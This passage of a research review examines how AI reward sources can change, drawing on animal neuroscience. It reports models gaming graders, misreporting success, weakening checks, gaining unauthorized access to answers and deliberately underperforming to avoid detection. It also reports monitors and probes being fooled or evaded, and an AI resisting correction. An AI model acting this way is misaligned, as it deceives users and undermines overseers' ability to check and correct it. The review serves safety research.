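The tests usually can't distinguish these motives, because a passing score is both the reward and the sign that the task is done. A model also normally receives no reward, in the technical sense, during an evaluation or ordinary use, because nobody is training it then. Yet the research organization Transluce found coding agents misreporting their success and weakening checks on their work in real sessions with users. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts showed flagrant or highly consequential cases, according to Rogero. These agents may have been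 following habits that training had rewarded, or trying to make the user think the job was done.

A few cases do distinguish reward-seeking from a wish to complete the user's task. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked an o3 model from late in its training run for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model ignored the user to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, but in their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts.

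Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card reporting that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So some of its success in training depended on modelling the grader as well as the task.

The system card for another Claude Mythos model reports that the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple desire for the highest score on that task doesn't explain why it gave up part of its score to avoid detection, but a model that cared about reward over a longer period might well do the same.

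Denison and colleagues' models provide stronger evidence of reward-seeking than most of these cases, because rewriting the reward code doesn't complete any task. But their training had rewarded them for gaming a series of environments, and they may have learned a general habit of changing whatever gets checked. A useful test would let a model solve a task honestly and then give it access to its recorded score. Since the task would already be done, the goal of finishing it would not explain changing the score.

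### Two ways for the reward source to change

A reward source can change because the agent acts on it or because ordinary training updates it. Denison and colleagues' models acted on it by changing the reward function, and the self-modifying coding agent did so by changing the function's inputs. In most of the newer cases, the reward source didn't change. For instance, when OpenAI kept training models that were successfully exploiting its systems, training strengthened their tendency to look for exploits but left the rule that rewarded them unchanged.

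None of these incidents clearly shows the second route, but one at OpenAI comes close. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and so did new models that OpenAI fine-tuned on their outputs. There was no tampering, and in Rogero's account the loop changed the models that wrote the answers, not the reward model. But if a developer had used one of those models to grade the next, the bias towards goblins could have become part of the reward source.

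This becomes more likely as AI systems do more AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. A model that writes a grader or selects training data for its successor changes a reward source with its developer's permission, so this isn't tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition. But if the model has learned to value passing tests over doing the work, it could build the same weakness into the grader. A reviewer would also have trouble spotting a harmful edit among thousands of routine ones, especially if it looked like a formatting change.

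Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 now rates the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as low rather than very low, in light of recent incidents. METR also tested the company's monitoring by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and plans. An AI agent's written reasoning is the equivalent of those notes, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning the cheating in their reasoning.

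## What the biological evidence implies for AI design

In most recorded AI incidents, the reward source did not change, so the evidence that learning can change it still comes mainly from animals. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on why the animals' reward machinery changed and whether software can change for the same reasons.

### From brains to software

A brain's reward machinery is exposed to change because it shares tissue, inputs and experiences with the part that learns. Both are made of the same kind of tissue, and when a mouse wins fights, a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens in much the same way as connections in the learning parts of the brain. Both also receive some of the same inputs. Hearing that there is a spider on your back can trigger an innate flinch, but only through concepts the cortex has learned. The same experience can also affect both parts. Weeks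 of fatty food reduced the supply of neurotensin in mice, and presumably also taught them what to expect from their cages.

An AI system can have the same weaknesses. If a language model grades its own answers, training it to write also changes how it grades, because both tasks use the same weights. If a reward function detects a concept inside the agent's network, its inputs come from the network being trained. If developers keep retraining a reward model on the agent's output, the agent's behaviour affects how the reward model later scores it.

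A software designer can keep learning from reshaping the reward machinery. The program that computes rewards can run on a separate machine, and after a year of training, anyone with a copy of the original can compare the two character by character, which nobody can do with a hypothalamus. The evidence on drugs applies especially poorly to software. Cocaine reaches the brain through the blood, and cells then adapt to the unusual chemistry. A program has no blood supply, and it develops tolerance only if someone writes it to.

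Software is easy to change, which also helps an agent that wants to interfere with its own rewards. As Byrnes points out in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), changing an AI's code is much easier than brain surgery. A rat can't reach its own set points, but a coding agent with the wrong permissions could edit the equivalent file in seconds. The biological evidence gives little reason to expect a well-isolated reward program to drift by itself, but much better reason to worry about one that depends on something the agent learns.

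### Frozen code with a shifting meaning

Suppose a greenhouse robot's network computes two numbers, a and b, for every plant it sees. Early in training, a happens to measure the plant's health and b its greenness. The designer notices this, writes the reward function r = a, and locks the file.

The robot keeps learning. The rest of its network uses a and b together, so it loses nothing if training mixes the two, as long as the later layers adjust. Suppose they become

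a = 0.6 × health + 0.8 × greenness

b = 0.8 × health − 0.6 × greenness

| Plant | Health | Greenness | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live fern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Live purple basil | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Plastic fern | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dead basil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plastic fern now brings more reward than a live purple basil, so the robot has a reason to replace the basil with the fern. Inspecting the reward file would show no change. Health can still be computed exactly from the network, as 0.6a + 0.8b, but the locked function uses only a.

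In the terms used for animals, this is learned reward content, although no setting in θ has changed. It isn't tampering, because nothing the robot did was aimed at getting more reward.

Language models show this kind of drift. Researchers often monitor them with probes, small classifiers that detect things such as harmful requests from a model's internal activity. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and left the probes unchanged while the models went through routine updates. Duan measured the chance that a probe would score a random positive example above a random negative one. Fine-tuning lowered this chance by at least 5 percentage points in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely without training it further, lowered it that much in only about 1 to 3 percent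 of cases.

As in the greenhouse, the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan could repair all 111 cases that needed it by realigning the new activity with the old, without new labelled examples. Training had not rewarded these models for fooling the probes, so ordinary learning was enough to cause the drift. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when training does push a model to satisfy a frozen probe, the model can learn to evade the probe and keep the unwanted behaviour. It also reports that training against probes that researchers keep updating can improve behaviour.

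The speed of the drift varies widely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model partway through its training performed close to chance within 1,500 further steps. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work after distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one. A designer therefore can't assume in advance whether a feature will keep its meaning.

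### Freezing the features too

One remedy is to freeze the features along with the scorer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a language model for correcting or retracting its own false claims. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward by changing its internal activity. With the full system, including the probes and a choice among 32 attempted corrections, the model made 58 percent fewer false claims. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction.

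The researchers then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activity, and the probes worked about as well as they had on the frozen copy. This is good evidence that drift isn't inevitable, although training lasted only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that with further training, evading the probes might become easier than learning the intended behaviour.

A frozen copy is stable, but it can't use anything the agent learns later. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) examined this trade-off in agents whose only reward was surprise. Each agent predicted certain features of the next moment in a video game, and its reward was the size of its error. If the features changed with learning, so did the reward for the same event. Features from a random network that never learned were stable but could miss something important. Agents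 with these frozen features beat random play in 70 percent of Atari games, compared with 75 percent for agents with one kind of learned features, so freezing made little difference in the games they trained on. The learned features did seem to cope better with new levels of Super Mario Bros.

Brains also have to deal with shifting features. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes how neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had already mastered a maze gradually changed which locations they responded to. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, a fixed formula for reading the animals' behaviour from such neurons became less accurate over days. Researchers don't yet know how the brain gets stable information from a changing code. Byrnes's Thought Assessors could do this because they keep training on what the innate circuits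 actually do. If brains work this way, they keep the meaning of a reward stable by letting part of the reward machinery learn rather than by locking it.

Byrnes also argues, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), that brains have a protection that language models lack. He proposes that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. A person feels bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the reward must depend on beliefs. But the reward adjusts the person's desires and not their beliefs, so it doesn't directly train the beliefs to hide the suffering. Language models don't have this clean division, and Byrnes thinks rewarding one for what a probe finds inside it is almost certainly a bad idea.

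Byrnes acknowledges that even with the separation, if an agent deceives people by chance in a way that a detector misses, reward will still teach it to repeat the deception. Separation also wouldn't have prevented the greenhouse robot's failure, because the robot's features shifted through ordinary learning about plants.

### Locking the reward function

The simplest design is to write the reward function once and prevent any later edits. This rules out rescaling and parameter changes in the function itself but allows state dependence if the designer includes it. Whether it also rules out learned reward content depends on the function's inputs. A locked program that checks a chess result avoids the greenhouse problem, but one that relies on the agent's own features does not.

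Developers have trained many systems against frozen reward functions, including the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested. Those experiments also show the main drawback, that the agent keeps learning after its reward function has stopped changing. Byrnes describes learning as making an agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. Freezing the function preserves those mistakes along with the intended goal, and anyone who wants to correct them has to be able to unfreeze it.

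### Rewards that run out

A second approach is to limit how much reward any one thing can bring. Homeostatic rewards do this, since a well-fed animal gets no reward from another meal. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, argues that designers should copy this because an agent that wants as much as possible of something magnifies any small error in its goal. If its reward shrinks as it succeeds, it will turn to something else before it reaches extremes. He notes that evolution has solved this problem so well for water that people have no equivalent of obesity from drinking too much of it.

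Millidge draws a bolder conclusion from hedonic adaptation. Simple circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus, keep changing what a person wants, and the far more complex cortex very rarely resists. He takes this as proof that an intelligent agent can let an outside system change its values and still behave coherently, as people would want a correctable AI to do.

The salt-starved rats changed their behaviour at once, which is puzzling because an agent that has learned its values from one reward function should need retraining when that function changes. Millidge proposes solving this by having the agent learn a separate value function for each kind of reward and add them up with adjustable weights. Suppose going left is worth 8 in water and 1 in food, and going right is worth 2 in water and 6 in food. An agent that cares only about water goes left. If hunger shifts the weights to 0.2 for water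 and 0.8 for food, left is worth 2.4 and right 5.2, so the agent goes right without any new learning. The sum is exact only if the agent's later behaviour stays the same. Changing the weights usually changes that behaviour, so in practice the sum is an approximation.

Hedonic adaptation is weaker evidence than Millidge needs. People's satisfaction hardly recovers after disability, and where pleasure does fade, a fixed reward function could explain it. More importantly, people may tolerate the circuits that make pleasure fade only because they can't alter them. Millidge expects that many people would remove their tolerance to pleasure if they could, and an AI might be able to. A satisfied agent also doesn't necessarily stop. A robot with a full battery gains nothing from more electricity today, but it could still take over a power station to secure next year's supply.

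Homeostatic rewards can vary with the agent's state. If their set points also adapt, as on a hedonic treadmill, the reward function's parameters can change too. Homeostatic rewards don't prevent an agent from learning what to find rewarding, because the level they regulate could itself be a learned feature. Keramati and Gutkin, among others, have tried such rewards in small simulated agents, but Millidge describes the evidence that his methods would work at large scale as speculative.

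A comment on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) proposes a different kind of limit. The designer would pass whatever the agent values through a curve that levels off:

u = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the amount the agent gets and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. With α = 0.1, a certain payment of 10 is worth 0.63, and no amount is worth more than 1. The agent would therefore prefer the payment to a coin toss for control of the world, which is worth at most 0.5. If it rated its chance of seizing control at 99 percent, a certain payment of about 46 would still be enough. But if it also thought people had only a 95 percent chance of keeping their promise, no promised payment would be enough. The commenter suggests an automated account to make payment more certain, and proposes the scheme for future training runs. The scheme limits what the agent would risk for its goals but does not keep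 those goals stable.

### Making repetition pay less

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the limit to repeated actions. The name comes from hormesis, in which a small dose of something helps and a large dose harms. The paper's example is an imaginary AI that turns all matter into paperclips because its designers told it to make paperclips but forgot to say how many.

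Henry and colleagues use the opponent-process theory that Koob and Le Moal applied to addiction, so an action's unpleasant after-effects build up if the agent repeats it too often. In a simplified version, the first paperclip in a batch brings 9 units and each later one brings 2 fewer. The fifth brings 1 and the sixth −1, so the total peaks at 25 after five clips and returns to 0 after ten. In the researchers' own simulation of an office with ten workers, the best batch was also five clips, and the limit was about 12. For a steady supply, the best rate was roughly one clip an hour.

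The result depends on how far ahead the agent adds up the effects. With the default settings, the substance behind the pleasant effect has a half-life of about 35 minutes, while the substance behind the unpleasant effect has a half-life of nearly three hours. An agent that looked only one hour ahead would miss most of the unpleasant effect and make too many clips. Henry and colleagues recognize that a short simulation makes repetition look better than it is.

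Deciding what counts as the same action is a harder problem. The plan uses a database of actions, each with its own settings. People provide the first entries, and the agent then sets the values for a new action by its similarity to old ones and stores the result. An agent that judged "build a paperclip factory" to be similar to "make a paperclip" might conclude that five factories were ideal. Henry and colleagues want the system to refer very unfamiliar actions to a person, but they admit that it is hard to say how unfamiliar an action must be before the system does so.

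Within each entry, the scheme permits only state dependence, since the reward recovers after a rest. But as the database grows, the agent can write part of its own reward function. This is learned reward content, which a cautious designer would most want to avoid. Rescaling and parameter changes also remain possible unless something else protects the settings.

Henry and colleagues simulated the reward but didn't train an agent on it. The most similar trained agents are Burda and colleagues' curious agents, whose reward for surprise also fades with repetition. Burda and colleagues found that an agent that controls a source of randomness, such as a television in its maze, can keep this reward from fading without making any progress.

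### Stopping the updates to an agent's desires

Byrnes's *Perils* essay considers leaving the reward function unchanged and limiting what the AI can learn from it. He imagines a future AI that, like the brain in his theory, has one learning process for knowledge and another for desires. Telling someone that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, for example, changes what they know but not what they want. A designer couldn't switch off the knowledge process without making the AI useless, but might be able to pause the one for desires.

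If the updates go on too long, the desires fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. Stopping updates after a fixed time is a standard way to keep an ordinary machine-learning system from memorizing the quirks of its data, but it relies on the system learning the true pattern first. Byrnes doubts that desires work this way. An AI that people scold whenever they catch it misleading them could learn not to mislead, or not to get caught. He expects it to first learn to avoid getting caught, because getting caught leads directly to the scolding, so stopping early would preserve that desire instead of the desire not to mislead.

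Byrnes thinks selective pauses in learning are more promising, and that human compassion may involve one. In his account, which he calls oversimplified, people have a learned detector for the presence of others, which can trigger sympathy even when they only think about someone. The detector updates when a real person is there and stops updating when nobody is. This would help explain why people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, although they could often get away with it. Drift is also a problem, because if the cortex changed while the detector was paused, the detector could become as unreliable as Duan's frozen probes.

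Stopping too early also has dangers. Byrnes considers the lesser one to be that the result depends on chance. Two copies of an agent might acquire the same desires in a different order, perhaps because of a different random seed, and end up with different ones locked in. The agent might also choose when to stop. Some people never try a cigarette because they don't want to start liking cigarettes, and an AI could avoid experiences for the same reason or edit its own learning rate. That would be welcome if its desires were already good, but an AI with bad desires could use the same methods to avoid correction.

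The greater danger is that a fixed desire can refer to a concept that keeps changing. If designers made an AI want "human flourishing" and then stopped updating that desire, its idea of flourishing would still shift as it learned about the world, as the greenhouse robot's idea of health did. A person who meets an unfamiliar case can consult their innate reactions to it, but an AI without those reactions would have only its altered concept to judge by.

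One commenter objected that even current models judge unfamiliar moral cases quite well. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, but he credits this to their training on human writing and expects reinforcement learning to matter more over time.

While the updates are paused, the reward function can still change in any of the four ways, but those changes don't affect the agent's desires. Developers already do a crude version of this when they stop training a language model before releasing it, but that also stops the training from teaching it facts. Opryshko and colleagues' agents come closer to a selective pause by discarding experiences that would change their values for the worse. Byrnes's version would need a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

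Another commenter suspected that the only general protection against changing concepts is to freeze both the values and the representations behind them. Prasad and colleagues did this on a small scale, but their frozen copy can evaluate a new situation only with the concepts it had when they froze it.
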